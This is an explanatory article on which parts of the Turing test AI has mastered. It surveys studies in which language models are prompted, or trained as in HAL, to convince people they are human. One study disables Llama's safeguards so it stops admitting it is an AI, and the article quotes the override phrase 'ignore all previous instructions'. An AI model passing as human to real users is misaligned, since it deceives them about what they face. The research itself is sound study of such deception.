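# The parts of the Turing test that AI has not mastered, and how fast they are improving

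## What the Turing test demands of a machine

In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to say which is the person. If the judge cannot do this reliably, the machine passes. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. For decades no program came close to passing, but chatbots that run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, now pass short text versions.

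A short chat uses only some of the abilities people rely on in conversation. People also remember what a friend told them last week, notice when a plan makes no sense, and understand hints. Turing's rules let a judge test most of these abilities, but a judge with five minutes will rarely do so.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator in one room questions a man and a woman in another, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. Asked about his hair, for example, he may describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. The players communicate in typed text, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire), so that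 the interrogator can't judge by their voices. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version researchers usually use today, the other player is a person of either sex, and the interrogator must tell the person from the machine. Researchers still use Turing's term "witnesses" for the players being questioned.

Turing limited the test to text to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. Witnesses may brag about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing wrote that the questions could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

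Turing's sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess, and the witness gives unimpressive answers that a person might well have typed. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621, which is wrong (the correct answer is 105721). Given a chess position with three pieces, the witness finds the mating move after 15 seconds. Turing does not comment on the arithmetic error, but later in the paper he explains that a machine in this game would make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it.

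Turing also made a forecast, which people often confuse with the rules. He wrote that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine would therefore fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test because it had fooled 33% of the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that this treats a prediction as a pass mark. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also distinguish the figure from the test's criterion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges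 as settings that a tester can adjust. Turing expected a full pass to take far longer. In 1952 he estimated that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many should be played, as Proudfoot points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Later tests have ranged from two-minute online chats to the hours of questioning in a wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The pass mark is also disputed. One reading takes Turing's question literally, so that a machine passes if interrogators are wrong about it as often as they are about a man who imitates a woman. Most recent studies use chance, 50%, instead. The choice may matter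 little in practice. When Temtsin and colleagues had people play the man-and-woman game with no time limit, interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games (43%). This is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, although with so few games the margin of error is wide (28% to 59%).

### One witness or two

Researchers now call Turing's 1950 game the three-party test because it has one interrogator and two witnesses. Turing described a simpler form, now called the two-party test, in a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). In this form, a jury questions one hidden witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a person, and gives its verdict before moving on to the next. Turing saw a weakness in this form, which was that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person might answer "machine" every time without proper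 thought.

The opposite bias distorts the test just as much. A lenient interrogator, who accepts any witness as human unless it writes something bizarre, would pass a dull, harmless machine in every two-party game. In a three-party game, the same interrogator has to choose between the machine and a person, and the machine will probably lose if the person is lively. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, regard the three-party form as harder largely for this reason. It compares the machine with a real person instead of the interrogator's mental picture of how people talk, and the interrogator knows in advance that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine.

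Two-party scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, as Wellyanto and colleagues report it, interrogators judged real people to be human in only 66% of games, so a machine that scored 50% still fell well short of a person. The three-party score, called the win rate, needs no separate human baseline. It is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, so at 50% the interrogator is doing no better than chance. However, bored interrogators who guess will also produce a 50% win rate. Careful experimenters therefore include a machine so weak that anyone paying attention should identify it.

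### Language models and how researchers test them

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further on feedback about which replies are good. It writes by making these predictions one after another, adding each to the text.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes. In their plainest prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. Their persona prompt added a character to play, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Each time the interrogator sends a message, the model receives the instructions and the conversation so far, ending with the new message. The context window is the limit on how much text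 the model can take in at once. The model cannot use anything outside that window, such as a chat from last week, unless other software has saved it and puts it back.

A three-party Turing test needs two people for every game, which makes it slow and expensive. Researchers test most conversational abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score means little without a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, notes that without a baseline nobody can say whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models all score near the top, and it then no longer distinguishes between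 them.

Conversation is awkward to test in this way because someone has to play the other speaker and someone has to grade replies that have no single right answer. Researchers often give both jobs to language models. A user simulator plays the human, working from a script or a description of what the person wants, and a model judge marks the result, usually against written criteria. This saves a great deal of labour but makes the results somewhat less trustworthy. A simulated user may be more patient or more explicit than a real one, which would make the model under test look better than it is. The Network's guidance advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to focus on whatever is easy to score automatically, which is a real danger when testing something like tact.

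### Two ways to fail

A machine can fail the Turing test because it lacks an ability that people have, or because it has the ability but does not behave as a person would.

Suppose an interrogator mentions that she left hospital this morning with her right wrist in plaster. A little later she asks the witness for 17% of 4,386, and it gives the correct answer, 745.62, in under a second. She then asks what she might do for fun this evening, and it suggests bowling. Both replies reveal that the witness is a machine, because hardly anyone could work out and type the number that fast, and an attentive person would have remembered her wrist.

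A model that answers a sum instantly is failing to imitate a person, and a line in the prompt can fix this by telling it to wait, round the figure or complain about maths. The bowling mistake is a failure of competence, so telling the model to sound more human does little to make it take the wrist into account.

Turing wrote that an arithmetic test would expose a machine "because of its deadly accuracy" unless it made mistakes deliberately. In his introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing*, Jack Copeland (2004) adds that the machine may deny being a computer, and may respond to a large multiplication with a long pause and a plausible wrong answer. Experimenters now build in some of this disguise. Jones and Bergen delayed each of their models' messages according to its length and that of the message before it. Excessive knowledge is harder to hide than fast typing. In their games,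 verdicts based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate. One interrogator recognised the person because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

Good imitation can also hide missing competence. A character who is bored, badly informed and hopeless at maths has an excuse for nearly every gap. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the prompt in an earlier two-party study gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, such a character, and they compare it to the Ukrainian schoolboy of 2014. A pass is therefore weak evidence about any particular ability. So is a failure, since, as Copeland observes, a thinking machine could still lose because its conversation was very different from a man's. Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness and not directly of intelligence. Most benchmarks measure ability but not humanlikeness, so an answer of 745.62 would count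 as correct however quickly the machine gave it.

### What an unrestricted interrogator could probe

Interrogators in real games test only a small part of what they could. Of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% included small talk and only 12% included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. An interrogator with unlimited time could test much more, but there is no official list, from Turing or anyone else, of the abilities to examine. The Network recommends measuring the sub-components of an ability separately. The division below is based on which abilities current tests can measure more or less on their own.

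- In a short chat, a machine has to get through a few minutes of small talk without arousing suspicion.
- Long expert questioning takes away the protection of the clock and brings in interrogators who know how machines fail, or who share a history with the person the machine is imitating.
- Commonsense is the everyday knowledge of how things work, which a machine may show when a question states everything relevant and yet lose when the deciding fact goes unsaid.
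- Some requests unfold over many messages, so that the machine has to piece together what a person wants from instructions that arrive a bit at a time.
- Consistency means applying what came up earlier in the conversation and remaining the same character throughout.
- Memory, in the sense of recalling earlier conversations, matters as soon as the same two parties talk again after a break.
- Social inference is the work of figuring out what other people believe, what they are hinting at and why something is funny.
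- Speech adds timing, interruption and tone of voice.

These categories overlap. The bowling suggestion is a lapse of consistency, because the interrogator had mentioned her wrist, and equally a lapse of common sense, because bowling obviously takes a working wrist. Turing's rules deliberately excluded voices, but speech belongs on the list because a machine that converses like a person would also have to do so on the telephone.

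## Short text conversations, which models now pass

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 405B have passed a three-party Turing test with ordinary people as interrogators. Jones and Bergen tested the models in live games with nearly 500 people. They posted their first results online in March 2025 and published the full study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, so most of the figures describe models that are well over a year old.

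### The five-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. The conversations had a median of eight messages.

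GPT-4.5 and Llama each played some games with the plain prompt and others with the persona prompt. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had only the plain prompt. The last machine was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with no language model, which uses fixed rules to turn keywords in a message into a question or a stock reply. The table gives the win rates over all 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | Overall | Games |
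|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. With the persona prompt, both models passed in both groups. With the plain prompt, both clearly failed against the students. Against the Prolific workers, their win rates were not significantly different from 50%, but each model played only about 70 of those games.

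Guessing alone could keep a machine's win rate near 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a deliberately weak machine. It won fewer than a quarter of its games, so most interrogators were paying attention. Because ELIZA is so crude, this result shows only that the test can detect large differences between a person and a machine. Carelessness also doesn't explain all of ELIZA's wins. Several interrogators chose it because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

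### How a machine can beat a person at seeming human

GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both groups. A machine can beat real people at this test because interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and chatbots write. A real person who writes stiffly, or who has little to say about their day, can lose to a machine that fits their idea of a person better. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

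GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so an interrogator who always reversed their first impression would have caught it 73% of the time. One could argue that it therefore failed the test, because it can be distinguished from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that real people differ in the same way. If two people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time because of their personality or way of writing. This seems right, but it also means that the difference between Llama's 56% and GPT-4.5's 73% is little evidence of which model is closer to a typical person. Once a model reaches 50%, a higher win rate shows that it better meets interrogators' expectations, and the test can no longer measure progress towards human conversation.

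### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too short to find a machine's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with a 15-minute limit and did not let interrogators finish early. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. The median conversation grew to 22 messages.

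GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again, and GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline statistically significant.

GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific workers, but the model and the time limit both changed, so either could explain the drop. Llama and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they played under both limits. Among Prolific workers, Llama fell from 65% to 56% with the longer limit, and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is large enough on its own to rule out chance. Within the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Ten extra minutes of this kind of conversation therefore helped interrogators a little at most, although Jones and Bergen expect tests lasting an hour or more to be harder to pass.

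### How quickly models got here

Earlier language models did badly in three-party tests. Jones and Bergen cite two studies, one by Temtsin and colleagues, in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

Models scored higher in the easier two-party form. In *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. In Jones and Bergen's first two-party study, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while real people did so in 66%. In a later study of theirs, which gave the models a persona, GPT-4 reached 54% and GPT-4o 77%.

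These scores don't form a single trend, because the form of the test, its length and the prompt all changed. GPT-4o scored 77% in a two-party test with a persona and 21% in a three-party test without one. The plain-prompt games are a better guide to the pace of improvement, since only the model differs. In those games, the win rate rose from 21% for GPT-4o to 36% for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released nine months later. Adding the page-long persona prompt to GPT-4.5 raised its win rate by another 37 points, more than twice the gain from the newer model.

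*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison of two model generations, using single written answers instead of live chat. People and models answered questions about short stories involving irony, persuasion or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 other people then judged pairs of answers to the same story, one from a person and one from a model, and had to say which was which. The study scored the judges using d-prime, a scale on which 0 means guessing and higher values mean better discrimination. When judges had to find the machine's answer, scores fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to find the human answer, scores fell from 1.10 to 0.27, not far above guessing.

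A simple statistical classifier could still tell the texts apart. Zhao and colleagues trained it on features such as length, typos and punctuation, and it separated human from machine answers with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers mostly matched people's in length, but they still had denser punctuation and lacked typos. As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same scale, far better than human judges. A model that passes a Turing test may therefore have removed only the differences that people notice, without learning to write as people do.

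The newest model in either study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so neither tested any models from 2026. Both studies also used only text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges were right 73% of the time in a spoken version of the test.

### What interrogators ask and what gives machines away

Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games mostly made small talk and rarely asked questions about knowledge or reasoning. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game's screen.

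Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"), but few people tried either. It isn't clear that the tactics themselves helped, because skilled interrogators may just be more likely to use them. Interrogators did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training data is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily imitate them.

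Interrogators most often based their verdicts on linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could report only a gut feeling. Verdicts based on how a witness handled questions were more often correct. One interrogator, for example, noticed that a witness always answered questions with questions. People who said they knew a lot about language models, or who used chatbots often, were no more accurate than other interrogators.

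The students were better than the Prolific workers at identifying each of the machines. They asked more logic and maths questions, and they could ask about things that other students would know, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### Training a model on the clues

Jones and Bergen released their transcripts, and other researchers have used them to find out how people differ from machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turned 557 of the paired conversations into a test for automated judges. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) trained models to imitate the human side.

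Hasan and colleagues also used 557 games, having dropped any in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. The researchers gave each pair of transcripts to language models and asked which witness was human and why. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 65%, and produced 2,735 reasons. The researchers grouped similar reasons and reduced them to 32 traits, such as "Uses lowercase texting style".

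GPT-5 then rated every witness from 1 to 5 on each trait. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements, learned how much weight to give each rating when guessing whether the witness was human. The 16 traits with the largest weights did almost as well as all 32, at about 77% accuracy. The human-likeness score of a conversation is the sum of its 16 ratings, each multiplied by its weight, plus a constant:

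score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

Here a₁ to a₁₆ are the ratings, w₁ to w₁₆ are the weights, and b is −2.662. Brief, casual replies had the largest positive weight (1.37), followed by typos and uneven punctuation (0.71) and lowercase texting (0.47). Some traits that sound human counted against a witness. Idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73, niche cultural references −0.50, natural follow-up questions −0.43 and slang −0.22. The models may have overdone these, since their persona prompt called for slang and knowledge of internet culture. The individual weights are uncertain, however, because traits like slang and casual brevity tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

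The score also distinguished humans from machines in 146 medical dialogues about cancer, a very different kind of conversation. A randomly chosen human patient would outscore a randomly chosen machine about 91% of the time. The machine was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and a newer model would probably be harder to distinguish from a human.

To train models with the score, Hasan and colleagues had several models write conversations for 1,800 invented patients and collected 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher than the other. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the higher-scoring text in each pair. Scores rose for seven models of very different sizes, and the larger models did not gain more than the smaller ones. The researchers examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B most closely, and its biggest change was towards brief, casual replies.

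In 326 comparisons, volunteers played a doctor, chatted with two simulated patients and rated which seemed more human. The trained version of Qwen had a win rate of 62%, the original version 54% and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 34%. These figures only compare chatbots with each other, because no real person played a patient, so they do not show that the trained model would pass a Turing test. Still, developers can evidently measure part of what makes writing seem human and train a model to do more of it. The training barely changed most of the larger models' scores on two benchmarks of emotional intelligence, which suggests that it mainly changed how the models wrote.

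### What the persona prompt shows

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the plain prompt, which didn't describe a person for it to imitate, and 73% with the persona prompt, which did. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so. In the previous section's terms, this is a failure of imitation rather than competence, and it is easy to fix.

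Jones and Bergen think a machine that needs such help still passes. Every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and ELIZA's rules are instructions that a person wrote. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also build the persona into the model by further training, so that the prompt would not have to add anything. HAL is a small step in that direction.

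However, Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models, so their results show what models can do with good instructions rather than what they do by default. The results don't show how well other prompts would work.

A harsher criticism is that the persona wins through superficial tricks. A model told to use slang and sloppy grammar avoids sounding like a chatbot without becoming any better at conversation. Jones and Bergen concede that the interrogators' interest in style gives this some support, but they argue that a model can't succeed on tricks alone, even if it might fail for superficial reasons. In a three-party game the machine faces a real person, who also makes typos and uses slang. To reach 50%, it has to seem more human than half of its human rivals.

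The reply is only partly convincing. Style can't save a model whose answers make no sense, and GPT-4.5's answers did make sense. But if both witnesses answer small talk sensibly, interrogators may have only style to judge them by, and HAL's largest weights were on brevity and typos. The teenage persona also did better with the Prolific workers, who were 39 years old on average, than with the students, who were 21. The workers' age may have helped the persona, but it can't explain much of the gap, since ELIZA and the plain-prompt models also did better with the workers.

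### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

An interrogator can follow up on a suspicious answer, unlike someone reading a finished transcript. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested both situations in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 preprint of a study that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in October 2026 as "Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and ...". The preprint covers three language tasks and three vision tasks, with 1,916 human judges.

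For the conversation task, the researchers collected 510 conversations between two people, two machines, or one of each. Most had 24 messages, on topics such as films and sport. The speakers weren't trying to expose or fool anyone. Judges later read the conversations and decided who was human. They labelled human contributions as human 66% of the time, but machine contributions as machine only 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues average the two figures to get a detectability of 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 means judges can't tell and 1 means they always can. Even Blenderbot, an early chatbot from Facebook, passed as human 67% of the time when it talked to another machine. Judges took conversations between two humans as human only 64% of the time.

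The result changed completely when the judges could ask the questions. Zhang and colleagues built an app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges, and the judges identified the machine every time. GPT-3.5 had a made-up personal profile but struggled to express human values and feelings. It discussed technical topics in chemistry and physics too easily, and it sometimes refused a question by saying it was an AI. Delays and word limits did not fully hide its typing speed and message length. The judges still scored 100% when the humans tried to pass as machines.

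Some of this was due to safety training that makes a model disclose that it is an AI. The researchers therefore repeated the live test with Llama 3 70B, a smaller and older relative of the Llama in Jones and Bergen's study, with its safeguards disabled. Over 188 games of up to eight exchanges, judges were no longer always right, although they improved as the conversation went on. This narrowed the gap between reading transcripts and questioning the model live. Jones and Bergen closed the gap for ordinary interrogators by prompting a stronger model to play a character. AI experts may be harder to fool, since the 33 who took part in the transcript-reading tasks recognised machine responses more often than other judges did.

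In a group chat, a machine also has to decide when to speak and how much. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) put 17 people and 19 AI agents into online rooms of four for three-minute conversations. Nobody knew how many of the others were human. Afterwards everyone, including the machines, had to name the humans in the room. People were 72% accurate and the machines 47%.

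Whether 72% is a good score depends on how the researchers counted, which they describe in two ways. They write that an answer was correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which a random guess would achieve one time in eight. Elsewhere they describe the figure as accuracy in labelling individual participants, and random guessing would get about half of those labels right. Either way, people found only 66% of the humans, and only half of the participants they named as human were human.

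The agents talked too much. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average. The agents' messages were more than three times as long, and each agent sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. The agent that people found hardest to spot, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, misspelled more words than any other agent. All of the models were small and free for anyone to download, and 13 of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the best models would do with the general public. It is mainly useful for showing that a model's habits can give it away in a group even when each of its messages looks fine.

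The machines did poorly as judges, whereas GPT-5 succeeded in the story experiment. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an even worse result, with seven chatbots identifying only three AI participants across 98 tests. A strong model can evidently recognize machine writing when it compares two answers side by side, but that does not make chatbots reliable detectors in general.

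### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Turing argued that if people can't tell a machine from a person by questioning both, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. A February 2026 comment in *Nature*, quoted in Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), follows the same reasoning. It describes the test as a way to find out whether machines could show flexible, general competence like that of humans, and says that the answer now "looks like 'yes'".

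The usual objection is that people are too ready to see a mind in simple programs, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. Jones and Bergen found partial support for it. ELIZA was about as successful as GPT-4o, which can write essays and computer programs, so their test did not rank machines by intelligence. The interrogators weren't looking for intelligence either, at least not the kind that chess and arithmetic require. Jones and Bergen therefore interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness. In 1950 humanlikeness and intelligence may have seemed much the same, because the most obvious sign of a machine would have been its lack of intelligence. Computers have since become so good at intellectual tasks that interrogators look for other signs.

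Others would drop the comparison with people altogether. An August 2026 article in *Science* objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human, according to a summary by CHIA, a Cambridge University research centre (*Beyond the Turing Test*, 2026).

Jones and Bergen's figures support the view that a five-minute chat measures humanlikeness. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and problem-solving ability under both prompts, yet its win rate doubled when it was given a character to play. This does not make the test irrelevant to intelligence, because interrogators can ask much harder questions than most of these people did.

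## Harder versions of the test: more time, expert judges and shared history

Ray Kurzweil has bet Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a much longer Turing test before the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

### The rules of the 2029 wager

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three people, one for each side of the bet and one in between, appoints three judges and three human "foils", who do the same job as the human witnesses in other tests. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates, the computer and the three foils, which takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The foils try to seem as human as possible, and all four candidates may invent a life story. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.

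The computer has to meet two conditions:

- Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer as human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking is the harder condition. If the computer were a perfect imitator, the judges couldn't tell it from the foils and would in effect rank the candidates at random. The computer would then meet the ranking condition 56% of the time (36 chances in 64). Whenever it did, it would also meet the first condition, as long as each judge labelled only the lowest-ranked candidate as a machine. A perfect imitator would therefore fail nearly half of these trials. A session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the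 computer has to pass. In three trials, a perfect imitator would pass at least two 59% of the time, and all three only 18% of the time.

Kurzweil and Kapor each wrote an essay explaining why he expected to win. Kurzweil based his argument on exponential growth. He expected computers to overtake the brain's processing power well before 2029, and brain scanning to improve so quickly that engineers could copy the brain's methods in software. He thought the machine could then educate itself by reading. Kapor doubted that reading would be enough. He argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine without such experience could not fool a clever judge who asked about it.

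So far, neither man has been entirely right. Language models learned to converse from text, without anyone having to copy a brain first. They also handle questions about human experience well, and these were among the least effective questions that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked. But Kapor had in mind a cleverer judge with far more time, and nobody appears to have held a session under the wager's rules yet.

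Barnett (2020) posted Kurzweil's wager as a question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In October 2025, the question's 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. A second Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), concerns a test in which the judges have plenty of time, know how these machines work and try to expose them. Also in October 2025, its 175 forecasters estimated that an AI would first pass on 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

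The two forecasts don't quite agree. If May 2029 is the midpoint, a machine has only a little better than even odds of passing the second test before 2030. The difference may reflect who answered each question, but the wager is arguably the easier test, since its rules don't require judges to know anything about AI. Both forecasts are over a year old and predate all 2026 models.

### Does more time expose a machine?

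A judge with two hours should do better than a judge with 15 minutes, but how much better depends on how clues add up. Suppose the judge in a three-party game scores each message for how machine-like it seems, and the machine's messages score only 0.05 standard deviations higher on average, which is a d-prime (d′) of 0.05. The judge adds up each witness's scores and picks the one with the higher total as the machine.

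After n messages, the machine's total is higher by n × d′ on average. The difference between the two totals also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2n). Dividing the first by the second gives the judge's chance of being right:

accuracy = Φ(d′√n / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

The median conversation in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had 22 messages. If each message counts as one clue, the judge would be right about 57% of the time. Two hours at the same pace would give 176 messages and an accuracy of 68%. Clues far too weak to notice individually can therefore become useful over two hours. The gains come slowly, though, because accuracy depends on the square root of the number of clues. The judge would need about 1,300 messages, or 15 hours of conversation, to reach 90%.

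The formula assumes that every message provides a fresh clue, but clues repeat because the same witness writes all the messages. Someone who writes stiffly will probably do so throughout, so the tenth stiff message adds little to the first nine. If any two scores for the same witness have a correlation of just 0.1, accuracy cannot exceed 54.5%, however long the conversation lasts.

Clues can also mislead judges. In the *Inverse Turing Bench* games, human interrogators were right 69% of the time when the machine had no persona prompt, but only 40% when it had one. A judge who takes a machine's slang as a sign of humanity will become more confident in the wrong answer with every message. The table shows the accuracy the formula predicts in each case, with a d′ of −0.05 for misleading clues.

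| Length of game | Messages | Independent clues | Repeating clues (correlation 0.1) | Misleading clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 54% | 53% | 46% |
| 15 minutes | 22 | 57% | 54% | 43% |
| 2 hours | 176 | 68% | 54% | 32% |

Judges also get tired, which would make the later clues less useful. But a long conversation might produce one very strong clue, such as a flat contradiction. A single clue with a d′ of 1 is as informative as 400 of the weak ones. This may be the best reason to expect long tests to be harder, since models tend to become less consistent in long chats.

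Existing experiments are too small to show whether longer conversations make judges more accurate. Even if the clues were independent, accuracy would rise by less than three percentage points between 8 and 22 messages. Researchers would need more than 5,000 games of each length to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, examined the effect of length using Reddit discussions. They kept the structure of real threads but had Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o replace every comment with one of about the same length. Participants saw the real and artificial threads side by side, cut to the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16 comments, and chose the one they thought was human. The 203 people who passed the attention checks were right in 61% of 1,205 judgements. They were right less often about Llama's threads (56%) than GPT-4o's (66%).

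Bouleimen and colleagues predicted that longer threads would be easier, but they found no significant overall effect of length (p = 0.36). People did best with 8 comments, the only length at which they did significantly better than with a single comment. With 16, they were close to guessing. The researchers suggest that readers may have tired, or that longer threads contained enough natural variety to hide the machine. The decline after 8 comments could also be due to chance.

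This experiment doesn't show what would happen in a two-hour interview. Sixteen comments take only a few minutes to read, and the participants couldn't ask questions. A new copy of the model wrote each comment, so no copy had to keep up a persona from one comment to the next. Some participants also seem to have relied on the length of the comments, which couldn't help them because the researchers had matched it. Length came up in 14% of the answers that the most accurate participants gave about how they spotted the AI.

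*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish experiment, tracked judges' opinions during 36 live games. Of their 178 assessments, 37% were right, 39% wrong and 24% undecided. Of their final verdicts, 47% were right, 44% wrong and 8% undecided. The judges evidently became more willing to decide, but hardly more accurate. Excluding undecided answers, they were right in 49% of all assessments and 52% of final verdicts. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but the model passed.

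The best evidence that more questions help judges comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose judges improved over up to eight exchanges with Llama 3 70B. Only 28 people took part in that experiment, according to Antipov (2026) in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*. Antipov also reports that the judges' perfect score against GPT-3.5 came from ten conversations. Judges with a true accuracy of 80% would still get all ten right about one time in nine, so the live test may have been less decisive than it looked.

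It is also unclear whether judges do better when they ask the questions themselves. In a separate experiment, Jones found that people who read transcripts of earlier interrogations were about as accurate as those who had conducted them. If asking the questions adds little, extra time would help judges mainly by giving them more to read, and less by letting them follow up on suspicious answers.

### Expert judges

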